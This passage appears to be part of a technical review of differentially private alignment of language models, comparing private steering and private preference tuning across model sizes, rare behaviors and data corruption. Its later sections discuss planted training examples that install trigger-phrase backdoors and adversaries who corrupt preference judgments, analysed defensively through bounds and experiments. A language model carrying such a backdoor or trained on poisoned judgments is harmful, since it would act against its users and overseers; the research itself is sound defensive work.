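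Two other baselines confirm that larger margins can accompany lower accuracy. Jiang and colleagues also randomized ψ with two general-purpose mechanisms, which treat it as if it could be any number between −1 and 1. The first, from Duchi and colleagues, has more than four times the variance of PrivDPO at ψ = 1/2. Both baselines had larger margins than flipped labels in all twelve comparisons on HH-RLHF, though two were near-ties, but flipped labels had higher accuracy in eleven.

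Privacy noise still affects the text that a model writes. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare responses from models trained at ε = 0.5. On HH-RLHF, it preferred responses from PrivDPO models to those from models trained on flipped labels in 58% to 70% of cases, and to those from models before preference tuning in 61% to 75%. Against non-private DPO, PrivDPO won 40% of comparisons with Pythia, 43% with Llama and 49% with Qwen.

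The PrivDPO experiments didn't compare non-private DPO with the untouched model, but the Bradley-Terry model can estimate the result if the judge's preferences are consistent. In Qwen, PrivDPO beat the untouched model 74.5% of the time and non-private DPO 48.7% of the time, which implies that non-private DPO would beat the untouched model about 75.5% of the time. Measured in log-odds, PrivDPO retained 95% of non-private DPO's advantage over the untouched model in Qwen, 77% in Llama, and 54% in Pythia. On the other two datasets, Reddit summaries and chatbot instructions, it retained 78% to 98%.

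The same Qwen model retained only 39% when measured by reward margin, so the choice of metric matters more here than doubling ε. A plausible reason is that a small change to the model produces most of the improvement GPT-4.1 detects, and larger reward differences add little detectable improvement.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could guess judgments from the training data more easily than judgments on new pairs. After correcting for what the attacker could guess without preference tuning, non-private DPO gave the attacker an advantage of 7 to 10 percentage points. PrivDPO at ε = 0.5 gave less than one point, as did flipped labels.

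These are the best results for private preference tuning among the methods here, but PrivDPO protects only the judgments, and the datasets are large. At ε = 0.5, HH-RLHF's 161,000 judgments provide as much information as up to 9,700 judgments without noise, compared with about 60 for the hospital's 1,000 judgments.

### Safety behaviors

None of these four papers measures refusal, sycophancy or any other safety behavior separately on a test set. Wu and colleagues use judgments of helpfulness. Chen and colleagues average one reward model's scores over prompts about factual knowledge, reasoning, summarization and creative writing. For HH-RLHF, Jiang and colleagues ask GPT-4.1 for a single verdict on helpfulness and harmlessness together, so a model could become more helpful and less harmless without its win rate falling.

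Cho and Sun come closest, with one example. A user asks for the phone number of Wayfair's chief executive, and the preferred response in the dataset says that the information isn't available. The private reward model at ε = 1 chose a made-up number from pools of 2 or 4 candidate responses, and a refusal from pools of 8, 16 or 32. They suggest that the small pools may have contained no good refusal. They present the example as an illustration and don't compare these choices with those of a non-private reward model or with a random choice among the same candidates.

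Overall win rates could easily miss a change in refusals. Suppose 5% of the test prompts are harmful requests, and the private model loses all of those comparisons instead of half. Its overall win rate would fall by 2.5 points, which is less than the variation between models in Jiang and colleagues' comparisons with non-private DPO. HH-RLHF has separate helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, so reporting results for each would be an easy first step.

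## Does the cost of privacy fall as models grow?

There are reasons to expect either answer. A larger model has wider activations and more parameters, so noise added to every coordinate has a larger total norm. For a fixed number of records and a fixed privacy budget, the smallest achievable squared error of a private average grows in proportion to the dimension d. DP-SGD, which adds noise to every parameter it trains, should be affected most, because parameter counts grow much faster than activation widths.

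But a larger model has usually learned more before it sees any private data, so it may need that data only to learn which of its existing ways of answering the patients prefer. And if its behavior or its training loss responds to only a few directions, most of the extra noise falls in other directions and doesn't affect the target behavior.

### PSA from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters

Goel and colleagues compared private and ordinary steering in four sizes of Qwen 2.5, with noise of 0.02 per coordinate. They plot the comparison only for refusal. The noise in each layer has a length of about 0.02√d:

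| Parameters | Width (d) | Length of noise per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 896 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 billion | 1,536 | 0.78 |
| 3 billion | 2,048 | 0.91 |
| 7 billion | 3,584 | 1.20 |

Goel and colleagues report that the loss from privacy shrank as models grew, on refusal accuracy, GPT-4's ratings of free text and MMLU. Private and ordinary steering also began to converge in the larger models. If nothing else changed with size, the 7-billion-parameter model would lose the most, because the noise doubles in length while the push can't exceed 1 per layer at any size, since PSA rescales the difference vectors. Goel and colleagues call the trend a scaling rule, but one behavior in one model family is limited evidence for a general rule.

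Their explanation is that larger instruction-tuned models already contain enough knowledge about alignment to depend less on the examples. If that is right, ordinary steering also has less to add, and the scores of private and ordinary steering would converge even if the noise removed the same share of steering's effect as before. For example, ordinary steering might raise a small model's refusal accuracy from 60% to 70%, and private steering might raise it to only 66%. A large model might score 88% without steering, 89% with ordinary steering and 88.5% with private steering. The gap between the two methods would then shrink from 4 points to half a point, but the share of the effect retained would also fall, from 60% to 50%.

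The 7-billion-parameter Qwen seems hard to steer. When Goel and colleagues reversed the refusal vector, which should make the model refuse less, refusals instead rose from 88.3% without steering to 90.0% with ordinary steering and 89.5% with PSA. Across six of the seven behaviors, reversed ordinary steering changed Qwen's scores by an average of 0.75 points, regardless of direction, compared with 4.8 points for Llama 2 7B. The average excludes survival instinct because the unsteered model's score on that behavior is far from the one Yang and colleagues measured. Goel and colleagues suggest that Qwen resists steering because of stricter instruction tuning.

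Refusal is also a poor behavior for this test because an instruction-tuned model that already refuses 88% of the time can gain at most 12 percentage points.

PSA may also steer some large models too weakly. The compressed Qwen model in *Rule vs. Consequence* had activations of length 430. In such a model, PSA's five pushes would add up to at most about 1% of the activation's length, and the noise to about 0.6%. The noise would be harmless because it is small relative to the activation, which is also why the steering would be weak. The MMLU results are better evidence that larger models tolerate noise, because they don't depend on how much the vector changes refusal. But if larger models tolerate noise because their activations are longer, a developer who scales up the vector enough to steer them will scale up the noise as well.

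Three scores at each model size would settle whether privacy noise weakens steering less in larger models: the score without steering, with clipped vectors, and with the same clipped vectors plus noise. Goel and colleagues report all three for Llama 2 7B but not for the four sizes of Qwen. The best test would use a behavior that the larger models don't already show and set λ at each size so that noise-free steering always gains, say, 10 points. If the share of that gain remaining after noise is added, averaged over many noise draws, still rose with size, then noise would weaken steering less in larger models.

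### PrivDPO from 3 to 32 billion parameters

PrivDPO protects only the judgment, by randomizing one number per example, so its noise doesn't have to grow with the model. Jiang and colleagues prove that the error of a batch's gradient along any fixed direction is of order

βG / ((e^ε − 1)√m)

up to logarithmic factors, where m is the batch size and G limits the length of the preference axis v. The number of parameters doesn't appear, although G could change with model size. Their size comparison therefore tests whether larger models learn more from equally noisy judgments. It doesn't test whether they can withstand noise in more dimensions.

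They trained four sizes of Qwen 2.5 on HH-RLHF at ε = 0.5:

| Parameters | Accuracy, flipped labels | Accuracy, PrivDPO | Reward margin, PrivDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 58.6% | 59.4% | 0.154 |
| 7 billion | 58.9% | 63.2% | 0.383 |
| 14 billion | 59.1% | 65.6% | 0.388 |
| 32 billion | 55.5% | 65.2% | 0.358 |

PrivDPO's accuracy rose by 6.2 points between 3 and 14 billion parameters and then leveled off. The gain must have come from larger models changing more in response to the private data, not from a better starting point, because the implicit rewards are zero before training at every size.

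But a better private result doesn't necessarily mean a lower cost of privacy. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a 2026 paper that fine-tuned Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on hospital discharge summaries, also found that larger models performed better at the task, which one would expect without privacy too. Jiang and colleagues report non-private DPO's accuracy only for models of about 3 billion parameters. At that size, PrivDPO retained 64% of the effect on accuracy in Qwen. For the retained share to be no higher at 14 billion parameters, non-private DPO would have to reach 74.6% accuracy, and its best result among the three small models was 66.2%. The share therefore probably rose, but confirming this would require non-private DPO's accuracy at 14 billion.

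Models trained on flipped labels didn't improve with size, and the largest did worst. PrivDPO's lead over them grew from 0.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 9.7 at 32 billion, although both methods started from equally noisy judgments. Every size used the same learning rate and most settings were run only once, so it's hard to tell whether the drop at 32 billion comes from the model's size, the learning rate or chance.

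Memorization of public data could also explain PrivDPO's gains. Jiang and colleagues can't rule out that the models' earlier training included public alignment datasets, and HH-RLHF is public. If the larger Qwen models had memorized more of it, noisy judgments would only need to bring out preferences the models had already learned. The hospital couldn't count on the same benefit with its own conversations.

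### When extra dimensions do no harm

Record privacy is where dimension should hurt, because the noise covers every parameter that training changes. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?*, work out when it doesn't. They study convex losses, for which the usual worst-case bound on the extra loss from private training is of order

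G·D·√(d·log(1/δ)) / (εn)

Here G is the greatest length a gradient can have, and D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. Li and colleagues replace the single number G with a sequence. They remove the part of every gradient that lies in the best possible k-dimensional subspace and call the greatest remaining length G_k. If all gradients lie in r directions, G_r is zero, and √r takes the place of √d in the bound. If G_k is at most G·k^(−c) for some c above 1/2, the bound becomes

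G·D·( √log(1/δ) / (εn) )^(2c/(1+2c))

which doesn't contain d at all. For the hospital's thousand records, with ε = 0.4, δ = 0.0002 and 3 billion parameters, the first formula gives about 400·G·D, ignoring constants. That is useless, since the starting weights are never worse than the best ones by more than G·D. With c = 1, the second formula gives 0.04·G·D for a model of any size.

The noise pushes the weights equally in all directions, but most of these directions barely affect the loss. A small penalty keeps the weights from drifting too far from their starting values. The proof sorts the directions into groups, each about twice as large as the one before, so that there is little noise in the small groups and little gradient in the large ones.

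This doesn't contradict the minimax lower bounds, because the hard cases are those in which every direction matters. Estimating a steering vector is one such case, since errors in all coordinates count equally. A wider model therefore still has a less accurate vector, even if its behavior doesn't get worse. If an algorithm confines the weights to a fixed region, the worst-case error also grows with d, even when the gradients have low rank.

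To see whether language models behave this way, Li and colleagues fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa, a small language model, to classify the sentiment of movie reviews. They trained about 7 million parameters at ε = 8 and reached 90% accuracy, compared with 92% without privacy. They then collected noise-free gradients from 2,000 training steps and found their main directions. When they trained again, they kept only the part of each gradient in the top 100 directions but still added noise to all 7 million coordinates. Accuracy was as good as before.

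The experiment supports the general idea better than it supports the theorem. The singular values, which measure how much the gradients vary along each main direction, fell as about k^(−0.6). That exponent can't be compared directly with the theorem's requirement that c be above 1/2, because G_k covers everything outside the first k directions together. If the pattern continues, that remainder typically shrinks only as about k^(−0.1), which is too slow for the theorem. By the same fit, about 20% of the gradients' squared length lies outside the top 100 of 2,000 directions, but the model evidently didn't need that part to learn the task. Li and colleagues say they haven't fully validated their condition, and they leave other models and tasks to later work.

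The evidence is weaker for preference tuning because the sample is too small to show how many directions the tuning needs. Jiang and colleagues took 32 gradient samples from Qwen2.5-3B and found that 10 directions accounted for 62.5% of their squared length and 20 for 89.2%. But 32 vectors can span at most 32 directions. Even if they were all perpendicular and equally long, 10 directions would account for 31% and 20 for 62.5%.

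If it needs only a few, DP-SGD should have done better than it did in Jiang and colleagues' test, where it retained about 3% of the effect on the reward margin at ε = 16. This may be because training hardly changed the model. The loss on test data fell only from 0.693 to 0.688, whereas seriously damaging noise would have raised it. Jiang and colleagues used the same untuned learning rate as for ordinary DPO, with batches of only 64 examples, so these settings may explain the weak result as much as the model's 3 billion parameters do.

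Developers can also reduce the dimension by training fewer parameters. *DP-SelFT* (2026) reports that private fine-tuning still often performs substantially worse than ordinary fine-tuning, but that restricting updates to a structured form helps. Its method trains only the parameters that matter most for the task, and chooses them using private synthetic data so that the search doesn't repeatedly use the real records.

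### Scaling laws for private pretraining

Scaling laws predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of data and computing power. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) fitted such laws for pretraining, where a model learns everything from the private data. McKenna, Huang and colleagues trained BERT models, which fill in missing words, at sizes from 4.5 million to 778 million parameters and at 18 noise levels. They calculated which combinations of privacy budget, batch size and number of people would produce each noise level.

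In this setting, larger models are often worse. For the same computing power, the best private model is typically at least ten times smaller than the best non-private one. With 10²² operations, it has about 100 million parameters instead of 10 billion. More computing power also stops helping at some point, unless the privacy budget or the number of people grows too. The table shows the best model size at that point:

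| People in the data | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5 million | 5 million | 17 million |
| 1 million | 5 million | 19 million | 17 million |
| 10 million | 17 million | 49 million | 70 million |
| 100 million | 130 million | 330 million | 330 million |

Five million parameters is about the smallest model size McKenna and colleagues trained, so the true optimum could be lower. In several of their settings, training on data from ten times as many people lowers the loss about as much as raising ε sixteenfold. For example, the loss is 2.81 with ten million people at ε = 4 and 2.82 with one million at ε = 64. To train a billion-parameter model optimally, they suggest using data from a billion people at an ε of about 10.

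Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, used a revised version of these laws to train a billion-parameter model at Google. The model satisfies ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, and its final loss was within 1% of the prediction. They compare its abilities to those of non-private models from about five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, it scored 11.2%, compared with 6.0% for GPT-2 and 39.8% for the non-private Gemma 3 1B. Part of the gap to Gemma 3 comes from VaultGemma's use of the older Gemma 2 recipe rather than from privacy.

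VaultGemma also shows how much the amount of data per step matters. At each step, the length of the noise was about 19,000 times the clipping threshold, compared with about 20,000 times in Jiang and colleagues' DP-SGD test. But VaultGemma averaged about 518,000 sequences per step, which reduced the noise to 4% of the greatest length the average gradient could have. Jiang and colleagues used batches of 64, so their noise was more than 300 times that length.

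### What carries over to alignment

McKenna and colleagues point out that the tradeoff between privacy budget, batch size and number of people follows from privacy accounting alone, so it should hold for any model trained with DP-SGD. They find that increasing one of the three while holding the others fixed has diminishing returns. The hospital can't fix its problem with more computing power, because even a batch containing all thousand of its conversations would be tiny compared with VaultGemma's batches.

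The advice to choose a smaller model probably doesn't carry over to alignment. In pretraining, a larger model uses computing power that could have gone into larger batches, and it has to learn language from noisy gradients. In alignment, the hospital starts from a model that someone else has already trained, and the model's size uses none of the patients' privacy budget. McKenna and colleagues leave scaling laws for fine-tuning as an open question. Their laws also predict the average error in filling in missing words, which is weak evidence of how often a chatbot refuses.

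If larger models do need less from the private data, it is because they learned so much from unprotected pretraining data. Sinha and colleagues warn that private fine-tuning leaves the pretraining data exposed. A developer who wanted to protect both the pretraining and fine-tuning data would have to start from a privately pretrained model like VaultGemma and would lose some of the advantage of size.

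### The largest models tested

Jiang and colleagues tested private alignment on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, the largest model in any of these tests and, to their knowledge, the first of its size to be aligned privately. Their test protected only the judgments. Private steering of behaviors such as refusal has been tested on models with up to 7 billion parameters. For preference tuning with record privacy, the largest credible test used DP-SGD on a 3-billion-parameter model, since the privacy accounting in Chen and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter experiments is flawed. Memory is one obstacle to using DP-SGD on larger models, because each example's gradient takes up over 100 gigabytes in a model with more than 30 billion parameters.

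Open-weight models passed 32 billion parameters long ago. Llama 3.1 has a version with 405 billion, DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion, and Kimi K2 has about a trillion. Developers of the leading closed models generally don't publish the models' parameter counts.

These numbers overstate the jump for steering. The largest Llama 3.1 has a width of 16,384, four times that of Llama 2 7B, so PSA's usual noise would be twice as long, about 2.56 per layer. In Llama 2 7B, doubling the noise reduced the average steering gain from 4.1 to 3.4 points. If steering without noise worked equally well in both models, and the larger one tolerated noise only as well as the smaller one, it would still keep most of the effect.

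## Rare behaviors and poisoned examples

A hospital might train a chatbot on a thousand patient conversations, only five of them about overdoses, and those five could matter more to the hospital than the other 995. Someone might also have planted five conversations to make the chatbot careless. Differential privacy (DP) limits the influence of any small group of records, whatever they contain, so it weakens the effect of both the overdose conversations and the planted ones.

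### Group privacy

DP compares datasets that differ in one record. To compare datasets that differ in k records, change the records one at a time. Each step multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, so k steps multiply it by at most e^(kε). This property is called group privacy. Takahashi and Hiraoka (2026), in *PrivCert*, state its standard consequence for total variation, the most by which the probability of any outcome can change:

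total variation ≤ (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^(kε) + 1) = tanh(kε/2)

The bound is correct but a little loose. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) prove in *Memorization Is Not Extraction* that no ε-DP algorithm reaches it when k is 2 or more. The exact maximum is 1 − e^(−kε/2) for even k, with a slightly different formula for odd k.

Rare outcomes face a tighter limit at first, because a small probability stays small after a few multiplications. If an outcome has probability π, one more record can raise it to at most the smaller of e^ε·π and 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − π). Takahashi and Hiraoka show that applying this rule k times gives the exact limit. At ε = 0.4:

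| Records (k) | tanh bound on the change | Exact limit on the change | Highest probability of an outcome that has probability 1% without these records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points | 20 points | 1.5% |
| 5 | 76 points | 64 points | 7.4% |
| 10 | 96 points | 86 points | 55% |
| 20 | 99.9 points | 98 points | 99% |

Suppose the chatbot answers a certain overdose question correctly 1% of the time without the five conversations. Adding them can raise this to at most 7.4% under any method with ε = 0.4. The same limit applies if the outcome is a dangerous answer and an attacker wrote the five conversations. These probabilities are averages over the random noise and the chatbot's random choice of words, so the probability for a particular released vector can be higher or lower.

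When δ is positive, group privacy adds a term of δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1), as *Tight Bounds for Differentially Private Anonymized Histograms* (2021) states. This hardly affects the bound on total variation, which *Minimax optimal differentially private synthetic data for smooth queries* (2026) gives as tanh(kε/2) · (1 + 2δ/(e^ε − 1)). At δ = 0.0002, that is less than 0.1% above the pure-DP bound. But the added term dominates for rare failures. If a failure occurs in 1 of 100,000 conversations, ten planted records could raise the rate to about 2,200 in 100,000 without violating the guarantee.

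Gaussian noise protects better than its (ε, δ) guarantee implies. By Che and colleagues' formula for Gaussian noise, noise of 0.02 in one layer, with 1,000 records, would keep that failure rate below about 55 in 100,000.

### How many demonstrations a behavior needs

PSA, the private steering algorithm of Goel and colleagues, rescales every difference vector to a length of at most 1. If k of n demonstrations show a behavior, and the others have no component along its direction, the behavior adds at most k/n to the average. The noise along that direction has a standard deviation of 2√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/(nε). Both quantities contain 1/n, so the push exceeds the noise when

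k > 2√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

At δ = 0.0002 the numerator is about 8.4, so at ε = 0.4 per layer the behavior needs about 21 demonstrations. Exact calibration of the noise lowers this to about 13. The table uses the classical formula and a dataset of 1,000:

| Demonstrations (k) | Largest push | Chance that noise reverses the push |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.005 | 41% |
| 10 | 0.010 | 32% |
| 21 | 0.021 | 16% |
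| 42 | 0.042 | 2% |

So how far the demonstrations stand out from the noise depends on their number, not their share of the dataset. At the same ε and δ, 21 demonstrations in a million examples stand out as much as 21 in a thousand.

The share of rare examples in the data affects a different loss, dilution, which occurs even without privacy noise. Ten overdose conversations among a thousand add at most 0.01 to the average because the other 990 dilute them. The non-private score already includes this dilution, so the share of effect retained separates it from the loss caused by privacy.

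Without noise, the hospital could undo the dilution by making a separate steering vector from the ten conversations. That doesn't work with noise, because one patient's record could then move the average by 2/10 instead of 2/1,000. The noise would have to be 100 times as large, while the push would be at most 100 times as long. Copying the ten conversations many times fails for the same reason. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) points out that the usual sensitivity bounds in private training don't hold for examples that the developer oversamples or gives extra weight.

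Twenty-one demonstrations have a detectable effect on the vector, but they are far too few to steer with. The sideways noise still has length 1.28, about 61 times the push of 0.021. At least half of the thousand demonstrations would have to show the behavior to bring that ratio down to 2.6, the ratio for a true mean of length 0.5. A rare behavior needs fewer demonstrations of its own if it shares a direction with common behaviors. Refusing to help with an overdose may need much the same push as refusing other dangerous requests, in which case demonstrations of those other refusals also count toward it.

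A narrower question can be answered with fewer records. Takahashi and Hiraoka's system writes reports about private data. It proposes statements without looking at the data, counts the records that support each one, adds Laplace noise to the count and releases only the statements whose noisy counts clear a cutoff. If a private method may release an unsupported statement at most 1% of the time, then at ε = 0.4 it needs at least 10 supporting records beyond the unsupported level to release a true statement half the time. Their system needs at most one more. Detecting a behavior along a known direction of the steering vector with the same reliability would take about 49 demonstrations. The hospital could therefore use a noisy count to learn that patients ask about a certain overdose, then have its staff write the demonstrations without using more privacy budget.

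A check of this kind seems necessary for private text. In Takahashi and Hiraoka's tests on chatbot conversations, Yelp reviews and other data, the output of private text generators without such a check frequently contained claims that few records supported.

### The cost hidden by PSA's fixed noise

Because PSA's noise is fixed at 0.02, having fewer examples weakens the privacy guarantee rather than lowering the accuracy scores. The total ε rises from 2 with 1,000 sycophancy examples to 6.6 with 290 corrigibility examples.

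To see the cost in accuracy, hold the total ε at 2 and let the noise grow. Goel and colleagues tested Llama at noise levels of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08, so the scores on either side of the required level give a rough estimate:

| Behavior | Examples | Noise needed | Untouched | Accuracy at 0.02 | Accuracy at the nearest levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 408 | 0.049 | 69.7% | 73.4% | 73.0% and 71.8% |
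| AI coordination | 360 | 0.055 | 22.8% | 29.3% | 33.1% and 32.9% |
| Corrigibility | 290 | 0.067 | 79.7% | 88.4% | 85.4% and 81.4% |

Linear interpolation between the two nearest levels gives a corrigibility score of about 84%. At equal privacy, PSA's apparent gain over the untouched model would therefore shrink by roughly half, from 8.7 points to about 4.3. Refusal would lose about a quarter of its gain. AI coordination scored higher with more noise, which is very unlikely to be a real benefit and suggests that single scores can be off by several points, so the corrigibility estimate is uncertain too.

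Better accounting lowers the total ε for the large datasets as well as the small ones, so the difference remains. Giving the 290 contributors the same protection as the 1,000 still takes about 3.4 times as much noise.

### When the model rarely gives the right response

In preference tuning, a behavior can be rare because the reference model hardly ever produces it, and the reward estimate for such a behavior must be especially accurate. Suppose the reference model gives a careful reply to an overdose question once in 10,000 times, the careful reply's reward is 1 higher than the usual reply's, and β, the strength of the KL penalty, is 0.1. Tuning then multiplies the careful reply's odds by e^(1/0.1), or about 22,000, so the tuned model gives it about 69% of the time. If the developer underestimates the reward difference as 0.8, the tuned model gives the careful reply only 23% of the time.

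Rare behaviors also get the least data, because the judged responses come from the reference model, which rarely produces them. Wu and colleagues trained on 38,821 pairs. Even if every pair had been drawn from answers to this overdose question, only about eight would have included the careful reply. After randomized response at ε = 0.5, those eight judgments together carry about half as much information as one judgment without noise.

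Wu and colleagues' method discounts uncertain rewards in proportion to (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1), so at ε = 0.5 the discount is about four times the non-private one. At β = 0.1, a discount of 0.1 cuts a response's odds by a factor of 2.7, and one four times as large cuts them by a factor of about 60. The tuned model then stays close to the reference model's behavior. That is appropriate when the rare response is dangerous, but it also suppresses rare careful responses that the tuning was meant to encourage. The hospital can avoid part of the problem by having clinicians write careful replies and including them in the pairs that patients judge.

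### Small groups in private training

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explains why a learner loses accuracy by giving up on rare cases. Real datasets contain many small subpopulations, many of which appear only once in a dataset of n examples. Some of these single examples come from groups with a frequency of about 1/n, and learning the right answer for one helps with every later case from the same group. Others are oddities that will never come up again. A learner can't tell which kind it has from one example, so the best strategy is to memorize both.

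Feldman calculates this for 50,000 examples drawn from a Zipf distribution over 50,000 groups, where the i-th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their group. A learner that doesn't fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible.

DP limits this kind of memorization. Feldman measures it by how much including an example in training raises the probability that the model reproduces that example's label. Che and colleagues show that under pure DP, a closely related measure, which replaces the example with another instead of removing it, is at most tanh(ε/2). This bound is about 20 percentage points at ε = 0.4 and 46 at ε = 1.

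The argument assumes that the other examples don't reveal the right answer. That assumption is often false for a pretrained language model, which may answer an unfamiliar question well by analogy. The theory fits exceptions best, such as a drug for which the usual advice is wrong.

Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022), in *How unfair is private learning?*, study private learners on data with a few large groups and very many tiny ones. For ε below 1.11 and δ below 0.01, their first theorem describes cases in which the overall error is at most 2.5% but the error on the tiny groups is at least 50 percentage points higher. It assumes a learner that makes no mistakes on any group with two or more examples. Group privacy rules out such a learner, at least when one group's labels don't depend on another's. The learner would have to change its answer every time the labels of a group's two examples changed,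 but DP at these budgets lets two records change any probability by at most about 81 percentage points. Their second theorem is more useful because it allows some mistakes and can require accuracy only on groups with more examples.

Experiments show large losses in accuracy even for groups that aren't tiny. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a classifier of handwritten digits and cut the number of examples of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500. Without privacy, accuracy was 97% on 8 and 99% on 2, a digit with its full set of examples. With DP-SGD at ε = 6.23, accuracy was 77% on 8 and 98% on 2. Clipping alone gave 93% on 8, so most of the loss appeared only once they added noise.

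The loss comes from how DP-SGD clips gradients and adds noise. A batch of 256 contained only two or three examples of the digit 8, and at first their average gradient was about four times as long as that of other digits, so clipping removed more of it. The noise was the same for all digits. Group privacy can't explain the loss, because at ε = 6.23 it would allow 500 examples to determine the model's answers about the digit 8 almost completely.

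Other methods may therefore do less harm. One is PATE, which trains many models on separate parts of the data and adds noise to their votes. *SoK* (2023), a survey of fairness, interpretability and privacy, reports smaller differences between groups with PATE at similar privacy levels.

How much a group loses under private training depends on more than its size. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) proves for small networks that the error from privacy falls as a group's share of the data grows, but it also traces unequal losses to clipping and to the strength of a group's features. In *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020), accuracy fell by 68 points on an underrepresented class and by 7 on well-represented ones. But on two datasets about people, Adult and Dutch, the minority didn't always lose more.

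For language, the evidence is older and comes from small models. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a model with 10 million parameters to predict the next word in Reddit posts. The private versions reached over 18% accuracy, compared with 18.3% without privacy, so average accuracy barely fell. But the private model was less accurate for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words. It was much more accurate for users with extremely small vocabularies, who mostly posted emojis and symbols that the researchers had replaced with a single, easily predicted "unknown" token.

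They also classified the sentiment of 60,000 tweets in standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. Private training lowered accuracy much more on the African-American English tweets. However, the test was artificial because, to make training converge, they had marked 90% of the tweets with an emoji that revealed the correct sentiment.

A hospital would need to know how much the noise weakens alignment on a behavior that makes up 1% of a mixed dataset. Goel and colleagues' results don't show this because each of their datasets contains a single behavior. One could measure it by mixing 10, 20, 50 and 100 corrigibility examples into a thousand sycophancy examples and comparing steering with and without noise at each count.

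### Planted examples

Che and colleagues note that a handful of planted examples can be enough to install a backdoor during instruction tuning, so that a trigger phrase sets off a hidden response.

In private steering, clipping provides much of the protection. Each planted conversation can move the average of a thousand conversations by at most 0.002, so ten can move it by at most 0.02, which is 4% if the true mean has length 0.5. The hospital would get this same protection from clipping without adding noise.

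The noise doesn't reduce the average shift, so the ten conversations still move the vector by the full 0.02. But the noise makes the vector vary by about that much in the same direction even without the attack, so an attack of this size changes the probability of each outcome only moderately. The chatbot could still behave badly both with and without the attack under this guarantee. If poisoning is the hospital's only concern, it should use clipping without noise.

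### Corrupted judgments

Label privacy can make poisoning worse, depending on whether the attacker acts before or after the randomization. Suppose a thousand patients compare the same two replies, and software flips each judgment at random with ε = 0.5. To estimate how many patients prefer the first reply, the hospital has to correct for the flipping, which multiplies any difference in the reports by

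c = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1) ≈ 4.1

If 5% of patients lie to the software, they change the true judgments by at most 5 percentage points. The flipping shrinks this change and the correction restores it, so the estimate is off by at most 5 points. If the same 5% bypass the software and choose their own reports, the correction multiplies their effect, and the estimate can be off by 20 points. At ε = 0.1, where c is about 20, it can be off by 100 points.

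Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, find the same pattern for RLHF and DPO. They let an adversary inspect the data and change a fraction f of the judgments. With a linear reward model of d features, the error in the estimated reward is at most of order

- √f + c·√(d/n) if the corruption comes before the flipping
- c·√f + c·√(d/n) if it comes after

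These formulas omit constants, logarithms and a factor that grows with the range of rewards. More judgments reduce the second term in each line but not the first, so a larger dataset doesn't help against an attacker who controls a fixed share of it.

In *Square χPO*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) replace DPO's logarithmic loss with the squared error between the predicted probability and the judgment. The squared error is bounded, which limits the effect of a single false judgment, while the logarithmic loss is not. For a weaker attacker, who corrupts each judgment independently with probability f, they reduce the corruption term from c·√f to √(c·f) when the corruption comes after the privacy noise. At ε = 0.5, this lowers the penalty for the worse order from a factor of 4 to a factor of 2. These are all upper bounds, but both teams expect the order to make a real difference because matching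 results exist for estimating an average.

Rarity also weakens the guarantee against corruption. The bound in *Square χPO* multiplies both the privacy term and the corruption term by √C. C is the ratio of the best model's probability of a response to the reference model's, averaged over the best model's responses. If the best model gives a careful reply half the time and the reference model gives it 1% of the time, C is about 25, and both terms are five times as large as at C = 1.

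Zhou, Wu and Orabona also tested the order in GPT2-large, using 1,697 synthetic judgments that favor low-risk answers to financial questions. They corrupted 10% of the judgments and trained with a version of DPO that corrects for the flipping. The comparison model was GPT2-large after supervised fine-tuning on the low-risk answers but before preference tuning. The table gives the win rate against it, as judged by a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, with the standard deviation over five seeds:

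| ε | Corruption before flipping | Corruption after flipping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.6% ± 5.1 | 65.4% ± 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 64.4% ± 2.8 | 58.6% ± 2.6 |

The difference at ε = 1 could be due to chance, but the one at ε = 0.5 probably isn't. At ε = 0.5, flipping without corruption gave 65.8%. Corruption lowered that by about 1 point when it came before the flipping and by about 7 when it came after. The corruption in this test was random, and an attacker who chose which judgments to change could do more damage.

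If a trusted party holds the data, corruption can only come before the noise. *Square χPO* proves that the errors from corruption and noise then add up, even when the privacy guarantee covers prompts and responses as well as judgments. The algorithm behind this result picks a model at random, with lower-loss models more likely to be picked, which isn't practical for large models. If patients don't trust the hospital with their raw judgments, it could give them an app that randomly flips some judgments and signs each report. As long as the signature can't be forged, dishonest patients could only lie to the app, and if they made up 5% of patients, they could shift the estimate by at most 5 points.

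## Testing whether a private intervention still works

Once the hospital draws the random noise for a private steering vector, the vector is fixed. The hospital can then test the steered chatbot on public or invented questions without any further loss of privacy.

A test measures how one particular vector changes the chatbot's answers, so a claim about the deployed chatbot doesn't have to rest on a minimax bound, which concerns the worst case and an average over noise draws. The test result holds only for questions like those in the test.

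If no public questions resemble the patients' questions, the hospital can set aside private conversations for testing. A pass rate is a single number, so with a thousand test conversations and ε = 0.4, the privacy noise is only about a quarter as large as the sampling error. If no patient is in both the training set and the test set, each patient's data affects either training or testing but not both, so the two privacy budgets don't have to be added together.

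### Drawing the noise again

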